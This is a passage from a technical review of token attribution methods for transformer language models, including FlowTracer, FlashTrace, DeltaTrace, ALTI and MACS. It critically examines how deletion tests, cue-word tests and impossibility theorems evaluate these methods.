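Some evidence suggests that the choice of layers matters. When Dong and colleagues used FlowTracer's scores in training, averaging only the middle layers gave better results than averaging all layers. They suggest that the early and late layers dilute the signal. Nobody has compared either average with a version that keeps the layers in order.

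### Masking the hubs of the reasoning

To check that high-flow tokens matter, Dong and colleagues ran Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. They blocked attention to 20% of the tokens, so those tokens could not pass information forward, and had the model generate its answer again.

| Tokens blocked | Answer changed | Correctness reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Highest flow | 45.9% | 14.9% |
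| Random | 29.5% | 4.5% |
| Lowest flow | 14.9% | 0.5% |

FlowTracer clearly finds tokens the model is sensitive to. The second column of results is probably the better measure. In the top row, 31 percentage points of the changes did not affect whether the answer was correct, which can happen only if both answers were wrong or if they differed just in form.

It is less clear that blocking these tokens interrupts reasoning. Many high-flow tokens are punctuation marks, line breaks, recurring variable names and operators, while nouns and verbs tend to have low flow. Dong and colleagues think the model gathers context at these tokens and passes it on. This is plausible, since a comma's representation can hold a summary of the clause before it. But the flow is computed from attention, so the highest-flow tokens probably receive a lot of it. Blocking them makes the softmax redistribute far more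 weight than blocking random tokens does. That could disrupt a model even if the commas were only attention sinks that carried no content.

A fairer comparison would block punctuation with low flow, or other tokens that receive the same amount of attention. A stronger test would replace the vectors at a comma with the vectors from the same comma in a copy of the problem that has different numbers. If the answer changed to fit the other numbers, the comma's vectors must have carried them. If the text merely got worse, the test would show that the replacement disrupted the model, but not that the model's reasoning passes through the comma.

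The training results don't settle this either. Dong and colleagues gave the 40% of tokens with the highest flow 1.5 times the usual weight in reinforcement learning. Qwen3-4B-Base then averaged 39.4% accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 37.1% with equal weights and 38.6% with a simpler attention-based score. Emphasising only high-flow punctuation and other delimiters gave 38.8%, and only high-flow content words 37.6%. Delimiters therefore account for most of the benefit, but emphasising a token can improve training even if that token didn't carry information to the answer.

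### Whether indirect paths improve the scores

Pan and colleagues motivate FlashTrace with a single example in which Qwen3-8B had to find several items in a long text. As the reasoning grew longer, its share of the credit rose from about 80% to over 90%. When the model answered directly, 26% of the relevant prompt tokens ranked in the top 10%, compared with less than 10% when it reasoned first.

In larger tests, FlashTrace did better than direct methods, but its extra rounds of recursion do not seem to be the reason. On MoreHopQA, its deletion score with one extra round was 0.128 (lower is better), compared with 0.146 for information flow routes and 0.286 for AttnLRP. The score was 0.127 with no recursion, 0.130 with two extra rounds and 0.133 with three. Pan and colleagues write that one extra round significantly improves faithfulness, but these numbers do not support that. A slower version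 that traces every reasoning token separately scored 0.116, so indirect paths may help if the tokens are not first merged into a span.

The evidence from variable tracking is also mixed. In this task, the prompt contains chains of assignments such as "X2 = X1", hidden among other text, and a good method should rank the relevant assignments highly. In Pan and colleagues' test, FlashTrace placed 51% to 76% of their tokens in the top 10%, compared with 14% to 25% for information flow routes. Liang and colleagues, who developed DeltaTrace, repeated the comparison but ranked only tokens in the body of the passage. Information flow routes then placed 81% of the relevant tokens in the top 10% on one version of the task and 70% on another, compared with 72% and 68% for FlashTrace. The poor results for information flow routes in the first test may therefore come from ranking instructions or other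 surrounding text too highly, rather than from missing the source.

VTRACE provides better evidence for indirect paths. Yuan and colleagues tested it on Qwen3-VL-8B with visual reasoning problems. They used both deletion and insertion. Insertion starts from a masked input and restores the highest-scoring tokens first, so higher values are better. Each cell gives insertion, then deletion, with image and text tokens ranked together.

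| Method | MMStar | MathVista | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.501 / 0.273 | 0.501 / 0.331 | 0.604 / 0.241 |
| AttnLRP | 0.529 / 0.219 | 0.512 / 0.274 | 0.615 / 0.191 |
| FlowTracer | 0.506 / 0.226 | 0.517 / 0.274 | 0.583 / 0.204 |
| FlashTrace | 0.554 / 0.204 | 0.574 / 0.241 | 0.629 / 0.178 |
| VTRACE | 0.581 / 0.180 | 0.647 / 0.178 | 0.660 / 0.159 |

VTRACE also did best when the test masked only image tokens. On MathVista, for example, it scored 0.662 for insertion and 0.311 for deletion, compared with 0.600 and 0.354 for FlashTrace. FlowTracer's weaker results are only weak evidence of how well it does its intended job, because it was designed to rank reasoning tokens rather than prompt tokens.

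Removing parts of VTRACE is more informative than comparing it with methods that differ in many ways. Without indirect paths, the average insertion score fell from 0.610 to 0.470 and the deletion score worsened from 0.187 to 0.273. Without the adjustment between image and text scores, insertion fell only to 0.602 and deletion worsened only to 0.200. VTRACE therefore depends heavily on indirect paths, even though its averaged matrix ignores layer order.

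These tests measure the probability of the whole response, including the reasoning, while keeping its text fixed. In the example, masking "6" makes "12" much less likely, but once "12" is in the text, "twelve" stays likely whatever the prompt contains. The tests therefore mostly show which prompt tokens made the reasoning likely. This makes Pan and colleagues' comparisons uneven, because FlashTrace's extra round explains the reasoning, while the direct methods explain only the answer. To learn whether "6" determined the answer through "12", one has to change "6" and let the model generate its reasoning again.

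### Signed scores for a complete response

DeltaTrace explains the reasoning and the answer together, so it needs no recursion from one to the other. It runs the model twice on the same fixed response $y$, once with the original prompt and once with the tokens of interest replaced by end-of-sequence tokens. It then divides up the difference in log-probability,

$$\Delta F = \sum_t \log p(y_t \mid \text{original}, y_{<t}) - \sum_t \log p(y_t \mid \text{masked}, y_{<t})$$

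among the masked tokens, giving each a signed score.

Instead of derivatives, which describe only tiny changes, DeltaTrace uses the slope between the two runs. If a step turns $a$ into $b$, the slope is $\Delta b/\Delta a$. For attention, where weights $P$ and values $V$ both change, it uses

$$\Delta(PV) = \bar P\,\Delta V + \Delta P\,\bar V$$

with bars for averages over the two runs. Working backwards through the model gives a vector of slopes $m_i$ for each input token, whose score is

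$$A_i = m_i \cdot \Delta e_i, \qquad \sum_i A_i = \Delta F$$

where $\Delta e_i$ is the change in the token's input vector.

Suppose a head gives a token a weight of 0.98 and copies a value of 1 from it. In the masked run, the weight is 0.5 and the value is 0, so the output falls by 0.98. DeltaTrace attributes 0.74 of this to the value (its change of 1 times the average weight of 0.74) and 0.24 to the weight (its change of 0.48 times the average value of 0.5). Frozen attention would assign all 0.98 to the value. DeltaTrace can therefore credit a question word that directs attention, such as "river" in the record lookup, even when the head is saturated.

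When a feed-forward unit's input is zero in the masked run, the slope equals $g(u)/u$, the factor that Kobayashi and colleagues derived from integrated gradients. In this case, a token whose only effect is to switch the unit off therefore still gets no credit.

Liang and colleagues compared DeltaTrace with FlashTrace on Qwen3-8B. In the needle tasks, the prompt contains sentences that give a number for a key, and the model must report the numbers for several keys or several numbers for one key. Recall is the share of tokens in these sentences that rank in the top 10%. Recall does not apply to the last two tasks.

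| Task | Recall, FlashTrace | Recall, DeltaTrace | Deletion, FlashTrace | Deletion, DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 keys | 46.3% | 67.2% | 0.068 | 0.072 |
| 4 keys | 39.6% | 47.2% | 0.113 | 0.145 |
| 8 keys | 7.7% | 13.6% | 0.352 | 0.429 |
| 2 numbers, one key | 53.5% | 77.8% | 0.069 | 0.060 |
| 4 numbers, one key | 49.4% | 56.8% | 0.070 | 0.059 |
| 8 numbers, one key | 19.5% | 25.2% | 0.183 | 0.116 |
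| MATH | – | – | 0.349 | 0.232 |
| MoreHopQA | – | – | 0.128 | 0.070 |

DeltaTrace had higher recall on all six needle tasks, by 5.7 to 24.3 percentage points. It also had the best deletion score on 10 of 13 tasks, including several not shown. The other three are the tasks with several keys, where it found more of the relevant sentences but did worse on deletion. The sentences a person would mark as evidence evidently don't always contain the tokens whose removal hurts the response most. For example, the question also matters to the response because it names the keys.

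The deletion test suits DeltaTrace because it masks tokens with the same end-of-sequence token and scores the same fixed response as DeltaTrace does, so DeltaTrace divides up almost exactly the quantity that the test measures. The recall results do not have this problem, but they favor DeltaTrace less clearly on other tasks. On 48 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several passages, DeltaTrace found all the supporting sentences within the top 30% of the text in 85% of cases. AttnLRP, which uses no indirect paths through generated text, did so in 88%, and FlashTrace in 75%.

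DeltaTrace also works on hybrid models, because the same slopes can pass through the memory updates of Gated DeltaNet. On Qwen3.5-9B, it had a better deletion score than FlashTrace on 9 of 13 tasks, but again did worse on all three tasks with several keys.

Explaining the whole response can obscure what influenced the answer. If the reasoning has 500 tokens and the answer has two, the total mostly reflects what made the reasoning likely. A prompt word that led to a long digression can score high even if the digression had no effect on the answer. Restricting the target to the answer avoids this, but the fixed reasoning then hides most of the prompt's influence, as "12" did in the example.

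### Conversations with several turns

The same problem arises when an assistant's reply depends on its earlier messages, which themselves depend on what a user wrote or a tool returned. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) traces such replies back from turn to turn. The method starts with a span in the reply, scores the sentences before it and gives each turn the score of its best sentence. It selects the top three turns and repeats the process for each one that the assistant wrote. The trace stops at user and system messages. A fixed rule links each tool result to the turn that called the tool, because no model generated the result. Finally, the method drops links that score less than 85% of the strongest link from the same turn.

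In one airline conversation, the assistant says that the customer's insurance will provide a full refund. Direct attribution gives the highest score to the preceding turn, which confirms the cancellation but doesn't mention insurance. Tokengeist instead finds the turn in which the assistant decided that the customer was eligible. It then traces that decision back to the customer's health reason and the booking record, and then to the user ID that the assistant needed to look up the booking.

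Tang and colleagues built a benchmark with 3,970 spans from 685 conversations. Direct attribution found between 11% and 38% of the original sources, and recursive tracing found between 82% and 94%. With the two strongest attention-based methods, recursion raised the F1 score for links between turns by 23 to 44 points. F1 also penalises incorrect links, so returning more turns would not be enough to produce this gain. However, direct attribution was bound to do badly because it returns at most three turns and no links between them, while the longest route from a reply to a source averages 6.9 steps in one of the benchmark's two parts.

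Selecting whole turns can also make the trace follow irrelevant information. If an assistant's message confirms a date and discusses insurance, Tokengeist explains the entire message at the next step, even if the reply used only the part about insurance. It may then trace the date to its source. Tokengeist thus makes the same assumption of fixed proportions about messages that rollout makes about representations.

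The benchmark tests whether a trace is plausible rather than faithful. Language models wrote its reference graphs, and people checked a sample and settled some disagreements. The graphs show where the information in a reply could have come from. For one part of the benchmark, GPT-4.1 wrote the conversations while smaller open models supplied the attention weights, so the traces cannot show how GPT-4.1 produced its replies. They may still help someone check a claim against its source. But Lee and colleagues found that measured causal dependencies between reasoning steps did not match the relations a reader would infer from the text, so a trace that makes sense to a reader may not show how the model produced its reply.

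## How whole-model attributions are tested and what the tests found

Nobody knows the true effect of each token on a large model's prediction, so researchers can only check attributions indirectly. Most tests remove tokens from the text and measure whether removing the highest-scoring ones changes the prediction most. Others compare the scores with those of another method, or check whether the words that ought to matter score highly. A method can do well on one test and badly on another, partly because the tests use different definitions of a token's importance.

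### Tests that remove tokens

The simplest test, which Abnar and Zuidema used for rollout, is the rank correlation between a method's scores and blank-out scores. A token's blank-out score is the fall in the answer's probability when a placeholder replaces that token. In *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, BERT chooses between two words, such as "were" and "is", and the probability comes from a softmax over only those two. The test assumes that replacing tokens one at a time shows how much each matters.

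Comprehensiveness and sufficiency remove many tokens at once. Let $f(x)$ be the probability of the predicted class for a text $x$, and let $r_k$ be the $k$% of its tokens with the highest scores. Then

$$\text{Comp} = \frac{1}{|B|+1}\sum_{k\in B}\big[f(x)-f(x\setminus r_k)\big], \qquad \text{Suff} = \frac{1}{|B|+1}\sum_{k\in B}\big[f(x)-f(r_k)\big]$$

where $B$ is a list of percentages. Comprehensiveness is high if the prediction collapses without the top tokens. Sufficiency is low, which is good, if the top tokens alone preserve the prediction. Ferrando and colleagues set $B$ to 0, 5, 10, 20 and 50. With this choice, comprehensiveness cannot exceed 0.67, because removing 0% changes nothing and the formula divides the other four falls by six. Values from studies that chose other percentages are not comparable.

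All these tests use unnatural inputs. A review with half its words removed and the gaps closed is unlike anything in the training data, so the prediction may change because the text is strange. Ferrando and colleagues cite evidence that this effect favours attribution methods that also work by perturbing the text.

There is also no neutral way to leave a token out, because different methods measure different effects, each of them valid. Sarpong and Commey distinguish between replacing the token with a fixed reference and averaging over the tokens that could appear there, given the rest of the input. Suppose a model predicts the word after "The key to the cabinets", and gives "is" a probability of 0.9 when the first noun is singular, 0.1 when it is plural and 0.6 when a placeholder replaces it. Replacing "key" with the placeholder lowers the probability by 0.3. If four fifths of the nouns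 that could appear there are singular, the average probability is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, a fall of 0.16. Replacing "key" with "keys" lowers it by 0.8.

Averaging over replacement words keeps the texts natural but needs a second model to propose the words. Retraining the model on texts with deletions makes gaps no longer unusual, but the test then measures the retrained model instead of the original. RIFT's replacement tests swapped each token for another of the same kind, which avoids most of the unnatural text but measures only the effect of what differs between the two tokens.

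### Gradients and cue words as standards

Comparing an attribution with gradients avoids deletion, but gradients are a weak standard. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* points out that different versions of them disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Gradients also miss tokens whose effect has saturated. Most importantly, a method that is more faithful than gradients must disagree with them somewhere, and this test would count that disagreement against the method.

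GlobEnc agreed closely with gradients in its developers' tests, but its comprehensiveness was only 0.174 when Ferrando and colleagues deleted tokens from short film reviews. In the same test, five gradient-based methods scored 0.199 to 0.223, and ALTI, which nobody had tuned to agree with gradients, scored 0.317.

Researchers also test whether attributions give high scores to cue words, as they did when testing Value Zeroing on single layers. One can add up the cue words' scores or use average precision, which depends only on how high the cue words rank. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* recommends such tasks because researchers have firm expectations about which words matter. Those expectations can still be wrong about the model, which may produce the right answer by default without using the cue, as Pythia models did with singular verbs early in training.

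A blank-out test replaces a word and measures how the model's prediction changes, which can check whether the model relies on the expected word. In "The pictures of some hat … scaring Marcus", replacing "pictures" lowered BERT's probability for "were" by 0.99, so BERT relied on the expected word. The product of Value Zeroing scores also ranked "pictures" highly, while gradient methods tended to highlight "hat", the misleading noun. This is only one sentence, but agreement between the grammatical cue and the blank-out score is much better evidence than either alone.

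### What the encoder studies found

Ferrando and colleagues compared whole-model attributions on BERT models that classify reviews and on one that chooses between singular and plural verbs in Wikipedia sentences. Each cell gives comprehensiveness, then sufficiency.

| Method | SST-2 (short film reviews) | IMDB (long film reviews) | Yelp (business reviews) | Verb number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.074 / 0.270 | 0.090 / 0.185 | 0.076 / 0.102 | 0.108 / 0.292 |
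| GlobEnc | 0.174 / 0.125 | 0.207 / 0.117 | 0.118 / 0.053 | 0.251 / 0.178 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.223 / 0.084 | 0.214 / 0.060 | 0.111 / 0.024 | 0.315 / 0.171 |
| ALTI | 0.317 / 0.044 | 0.308 / 0.031 | 0.255 / 0.022 | 0.372 / 0.088 |

ALTI did best on every dataset, and rollout did worst by a wide margin. The paper also gives a comprehensiveness of 0.221 for ALTI on Yelp elsewhere, which would not change the order. The comparison does not include a random ranking, so it is hard to tell how much better than chance rollout was.

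Most of ALTI's advantage over vector lengths comes from measuring closeness to the output. On SST-2, multiplying Euclidean lengths across BERT's layers gave a comprehensiveness of 0.134. Measuring Euclidean distance from the output instead raised it to 0.300, and switching to the L1 norm added only 0.017. Switching to the L1 norm helped more in RoBERTa, raising comprehensiveness from 0.230 to 0.269.

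*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* used blank-out correlation on short sentences that test grammatical agreement. It multiplied each kind of layer score across all 12 layers of BERT.

| Score | Pre-trained BERT | Fine-tuned BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| ALTI | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Vector lengths, attention only | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Vector lengths, attention and residual | 0.03 | −0.05 |
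| Vector lengths, whole attention block | −0.08 | −0.17 |
| GlobEnc | −0.01 | −0.09 |
| Attention weights | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| Random scores | −0.01 | 0.00 |

Even the best of these correlations are low, but high values are hard to reach in this test. Suppose the cue is the only word that matters much, and the blank-out scores of the other tokens differ only by noise. In a text of $n$ tokens, a method that always ranks the cue first and orders the rest at random has an expected rank correlation of $3/(n+1)$. The sentence about the hat has 11 tokens, counting punctuation, the hidden word and BERT's special tokens, which gives 0.25. Value Zeroing's 0.26 and 0.31 are therefore about what we would expect from a method that finds only the cue.

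This also helps explain why GlobEnc does fairly well in one study and very poorly in the other. Comprehensiveness depends on the top-ranked tokens, whereas a rank correlation gives equal weight to the order of all tokens. How a method treats a token's own position may also matter, since adding the residual connection lowered the correlation for vector lengths from 0.19 to 0.03. But that can't be the whole explanation, because ALTI also includes the residual connection.

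Results also vary with the model. Rollout's comprehensiveness on SST-2 was 0.152 in DistilBERT, twice its value in BERT. This fits the finding that multiplying matrices across many layers makes the rows of a rollout alike, since DistilBERT has half as many layers as BERT. However, the two models also differ in other ways. Two versions of integrated gradients, which differ only in how they reduce each token's vector of scores to one number, ranked in opposite orders in BERT and RoBERTa.

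In both studies, the paper's own method performed best. ALTI's lead over GlobEnc is the more trustworthy result because researchers who had developed neither method also found it in a test. The only evidence for Value Zeroing's lead over ALTI is a single study of short sentences, each with one decisive word.

Ferrando and colleagues also tested robustness by fine-tuning ten copies of BERT that differed only in their random starting points and comparing the attributions for the same texts. ALTI's rankings varied less across copies than those of gradient methods. This consistency is convenient for users but is weak evidence of faithfulness. A score that always ranked tokens by their position in the text would be perfectly robust. Two models can also reach the same prediction by relying on different words, in which case faithful attributions may differ between them.

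### When either of two words is enough

Suppose a review contains "superb" and "brilliant", and the model calls it positive if at least one of them is present. The table compares this model with one that needs both words and one that ignores them. An output of 1 means "positive".

| | Full text | One word removed | Both removed | Blank-out score of each word | Shapley value of each word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
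| Either word is enough | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both words are necessary | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Neither word matters | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Blank-out scores cannot distinguish a model for which either word is enough from one that ignores both. Shapley values can, but they do not show whether the words are substitutes or depend on each other. A better scoring rule would not solve this, because the scores cannot always give the effect of removing each word alone and also sum to the effect of removing both. When either word is enough, both scores would have to be 0 and also add up to 1.

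The missing piece is a number for the pair. Let $D$ be the fall in the output when one removes a set of words. The interaction between words $a$ and $b$ is

$$I_{ab} = D(\{a,b\}) - D(\{a\}) - D(\{b\})$$

It is 1 if either word is enough, −1 if both are necessary and 0 if neither matters. Raiyan and colleagues define the same quantity in their work on shortening prompts, but expect it to be negative for redundant tokens. Here redundancy makes it positive, because only removing both words causes harm. A text of 100 tokens has 4,950 pairs, and three or more words can share the same information, so a complete account quickly becomes too long to read.

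Redundancy also affects the tests. For a ten-word review, one attribution might rank "superb" and "brilliant" at the top, while another ranks "superb" first and "brilliant" last. Removing the top 20% of words reverses the prediction under the first attribution, but under the second the prediction survives even the removal of half the text. Both have equally good sufficiency because "superb" alone preserves the prediction. Comprehensiveness therefore rewards finding all the evidence, while sufficiency only requires finding enough of it. Blank-out correlation even penalises an attribution for scoring either word above the filler.

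This may have happened on Yelp, where ALTI's comprehensiveness was more than twice that of integrated gradients but its sufficiency was almost the same. Reviewers tend to repeat their verdict in long reviews. In one of Ferrando and colleagues' examples, ALTI highlighted both the complaint about the food and the stomach aches that followed.

### What the impossibility theorems cover

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some popular methods can do no better than guessing at certain questions about a model. Their theorem covers methods with two properties. A method $\Phi$ is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output for $x$ and the average output over a baseline distribution $\mu$:

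$$\sum_j \Phi(f,\mu,x)_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu} f(X)$$

It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions $f_j(x_j)$ of single features, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values.

The theorem concerns a user who sees only the attribution and wants to know how the output changes when one feature moves within a distance $\delta$ of its current value. Suppose there are two candidate behaviours, such as rising and falling. Specificity is the worst-case probability that the user correctly recognises a model with one behaviour, and sensitivity is the same for the other. For any rule the user might follow,

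$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both. The proof requires an input that can vary continuously, a baseline with some weight outside the neighbourhood of interest, and a class of models flexible enough to combine either behaviour with piecewise linear functions elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size usually meet the last condition.

A model with a single input shows why the theorem holds. Let the input be 1 and the baseline 0. Completeness alone fixes the score at $f(1) - f(0)$. Two functions can both equal 0 at the baseline and 0.5 at the input, even though one is increasing at 1 and the other is decreasing. Both get a score of 0.5, so the user can't tell from the score whether to raise or lower the input. The gradient at 1 distinguishes them, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients can reliably detect local sensitivity if the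 neighbourhood is small enough.

The theorem covers the worst case, so it does not imply that these scores are misleading for every trained network. The researchers also tested networks trained on eight standard table and image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients predicted whether raising a feature would raise the output about as well as random guessing. On images, gradients did no better.

Most of the methods for combining layers fall outside the theorem. Rollout, GlobEnc, ALTI and products of rescaled Value Zeroing scores give shares that sum to one whatever the model's output, so they are not complete in the sense the theorem requires. Attention flow scores do not add up to a change in output either. DecompX scores add up to the score of a class, but not to a difference from a baseline. DeltaTrace divides up such a difference, and is complete for the one masked prompt it uses as a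 baseline. Showing that it is also linear would require a separate proof, because its scores depend on how a network computes a function and not only on the function itself. Even the integrated gradients in Ferrando and colleagues' table are not covered, because taking the length of each token's vector of scores and then rescaling destroys completeness.

A method that falls outside the theorem can still be unreliable. Rollout, for example, ignores the output layer, so it cannot distinguish words that support an answer from words that oppose it. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question concretely and then running the model repeatedly on changed inputs, as a replacement test does.

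The theorem shows that having both properties does not help a method answer certain questions. Methods can have both, as integrated gradients and SHAP do. Sarpong and Commey therefore overstate the theorem when they summarise it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, so that disagreement between methods is unavoidable.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features carry overlapping information, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Equally good models can rely on different features, so a ranking that is faithful to each model must change from one model to the next. This casts doubt on using stability across retrained models as a test, since ten copies of BERT that rely on different redundant words should get different scores. The proof does not rule out a faithful attribution for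 a single trained model.

### A test on a larger decoder

*Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* tested attributions on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and introduced a method called MACS. For each input token $i$, MACS takes the strongest attention weight that any head gives it from the position making the prediction, and multiplies these maxima across layers:

$$c_i = \prod_l \Big(\alpha \max_h a_i^{l,h} + 1 - \alpha\Big), \qquad \alpha = 0.8$$

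Attention to already generated tokens also counts, and is spread evenly over the input tokens. The constant $1-\alpha$ keeps a token's score from falling to zero when one layer gives it no attention. With two layers, a token with maxima of 0.9 and 0 scores 0.92 × 0.2 = 0.18, while a token with 0.2 in both scores 0.36² = 0.13. Without the constant, their scores would be 0 and 0.04.

The test used 350 questions from SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase in a given passage. The first column of results shows how highly each method ranked the words of the answer, measured by the area under the precision–recall curve. The other columns compare removing the most influential tokens first with removing the least influential first. Better methods have more positive scores for similarity to the original response and more negative scores for perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns the text a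 lower probability. AtMan changes the attention given to one token at a time and measures the effect on the output.

| Method | Finding the answer | Similarity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.113 | −0.006 | 0.003 |
| Rollout | 0.147 | 0.082 | −0.039 |
| AtMan | 0.315 | 0.055 | −0.021 |
| AttnLRP | 0.565 | 0.323 | −0.126 |
| MACS | 0.601 | 0.315 | −0.118 |

MACS and AttnLRP did about equally well, given margins of error of up to 0.03. Rollout was barely better than chance at finding the answer. AtMan was twice as good as rollout at finding the answer but did slightly worse when tokens were removed, so the method that ranked the expected words higher did not identify tokens with a larger effect on the response.

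The researchers removed tokens more gently than the encoder studies did. They blocked all attention to a token instead of deleting it, which leaves the other tokens in their places. The test of finding the answer was more lenient than it looks, because each method produced scores at every generated token and the test kept the best step, which can't be identified without knowing the answer. In 97.68% of cases, the best step for MACS came before the model began to write the answer, which at least suggests that the scores reflect the search for the answer and not just the copying of its words.

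MACS ignores context mixing. It considers only direct links from the final position to each token's position, as if each position still held only its original token. Its success fits Jin and colleagues' finding that the best path in RIFT was nearly always a single jump. However, both studies asked models to find something in a text. Direct links may be a much worse guide when the answer depends on combining several parts of the text. MACS also slowed generation by only 23%, compared with 53% for AttnLRP and 59% for rollout.

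### Detecting invented translations

Attributions can also help detect hallucinations, the fluent sentences unrelated to the source text that translation models sometimes produce. A version of ALTI called ALTI+ divides the credit for each translated word between the source sentence and the part of the translation already written. If the source contributes little, the model may be hallucinating. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022) provoked hallucinations by inserting an unknown token at the start of the translation, and found that the source then contributed little to the output.

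Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, tested the idea on hallucinations that arose naturally. They used 3,415 German-to-English translations, of which professional annotators had judged 323 to be hallucinations. The score for a translation was the source's total contribution, averaged over the translated words. The table gives each detector's precision, in percent, when it catches 90% of the hallucinations. Log-probability is based on the probability the model assigns to its own translation, and LaBSE is a separate model that compares the meanings of two sentences.

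| Detector | Fully detached from the source | All hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 31.0 | 13.9 |
| ALTI+ | 67.4 | 12.5 |
| LaBSE | 70.3 | 25.9 |

At detecting translations with no connection to the source, ALTI+ was more than twice as precise as log-probability and nearly matched the external model. At detecting hallucinations in general, it was hardly better at this setting than flagging every translation, which would give a precision of 9.5%. Averaging over words probably explains the difference, as Dale and colleagues suggest. If the source contributes 60% to a normal word and 20% to an invented one, a completely invented translation averages 20%, but a ten-word translation with three invented words averages 48%, which is easy to confuse with ordinary variation.

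They also used ALTI+ to choose between ten alternative translations of the same sentence. In a human evaluation of 200 sentences, the share of correct translations rose from 20% to 49%, compared with 54% with a dedicated quality-estimation model and 56% with LaBSE. The evaluation did not include an alternative picked at random, so some of the gain may come from translating again.

In *HalOmi*, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison on 18 translation directions with a multilingual model and got different results. Log-probability was the most reliable internal signal for flagging whole translations as hallucinated. ALTI was better at finding individual invented words and omissions, where a source word contributes to nothing in the translation. A detector based on unusual attention patterns, which had worked well on the German–English data, was close to chance at detecting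 hallucinations. The researchers also found that conclusions drawn from artificially provoked hallucinations are unlikely to hold for natural ones.

These experiments support ALTI+ as a measure of how much a model draws on the source as a whole. Measuring this total is easier than ranking single words, because errors in dividing credit between source words cancel out in the sum. The word-level results are therefore better evidence for the attribution method.

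### Shortening prompts

Raiyan and colleagues shorten prompts for larger models using GlobEnc or DecompX scores from BERT. They also ran controls that kept random tokens or the lowest-scoring tokens instead, which makes their experiment a useful test of the scores. The table shows results for sentiment classification and grade-school mathematics with OpenAI's o3-mini, and for question answering with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. LLMLingua-2 and Selective Context are existing tools for shortening prompts. Two values in a cell come from the GlobEnc and DecompX versions of the control.

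| Tokens kept | Sentiment, half kept | Questions, half kept | Mathematics, 80% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole prompt | 0.957 | 0.880 | 0.961 |
| Highest GlobEnc scores | 0.932 | 0.827 | 0.724 |
| Highest DecompX scores | 0.641 | 0.774 | 0.850 |
| LLMLingua-2 | 0.910 | 0.810 | 0.920 |
| Selective Context | 0.671 | 0.750 | 0.830 |
| Random tokens | 0.886 / 0.893 | 0.713 / 0.734 | 0.373 / 0.381 |
| Lowest scores | 0.626 / 0.696 | 0.625 / 0.670 | 0.040 / 0.045 |

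In the mathematics tests, the scores helped identify which tokens mattered, even when a different model read the prompt. Removing a random fifth of the tokens cut the success rate to about 0.38, while removing the highest-scoring fifth cut it to about 0.04. But removing the lowest-scoring fifth also lowered the success rate considerably, and LLMLingua-2 did better than both attribution methods.

On sentiment, GlobEnc did slightly better than random tokens, and DecompX did worse. The half of the tokens that DecompX scored highest was even less useful than the half it scored lowest. This is surprising because DecompX did well in deletion tests on BERT. Raiyan and colleagues suggest that the way DecompX scores parts of words may not suit these tasks. Another possible reason is that DecompX scores can be positive or negative, so keeping the highest ones discards words that count against BERT's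 prediction, which the larger model may need. The result shows that a good deletion score on one model does not guarantee that the top-ranked words make a good summary for another.

o3-mini still classified 91.4% of the reviews correctly when only the 80% of tokens with the lowest GlobEnc scores remained. Raiyan and colleagues suspect that the models had seen the test data in training, though they acknowledge other explanations. Redundancy is a simple one: a review that loses its most telling words usually has others that say the same thing.
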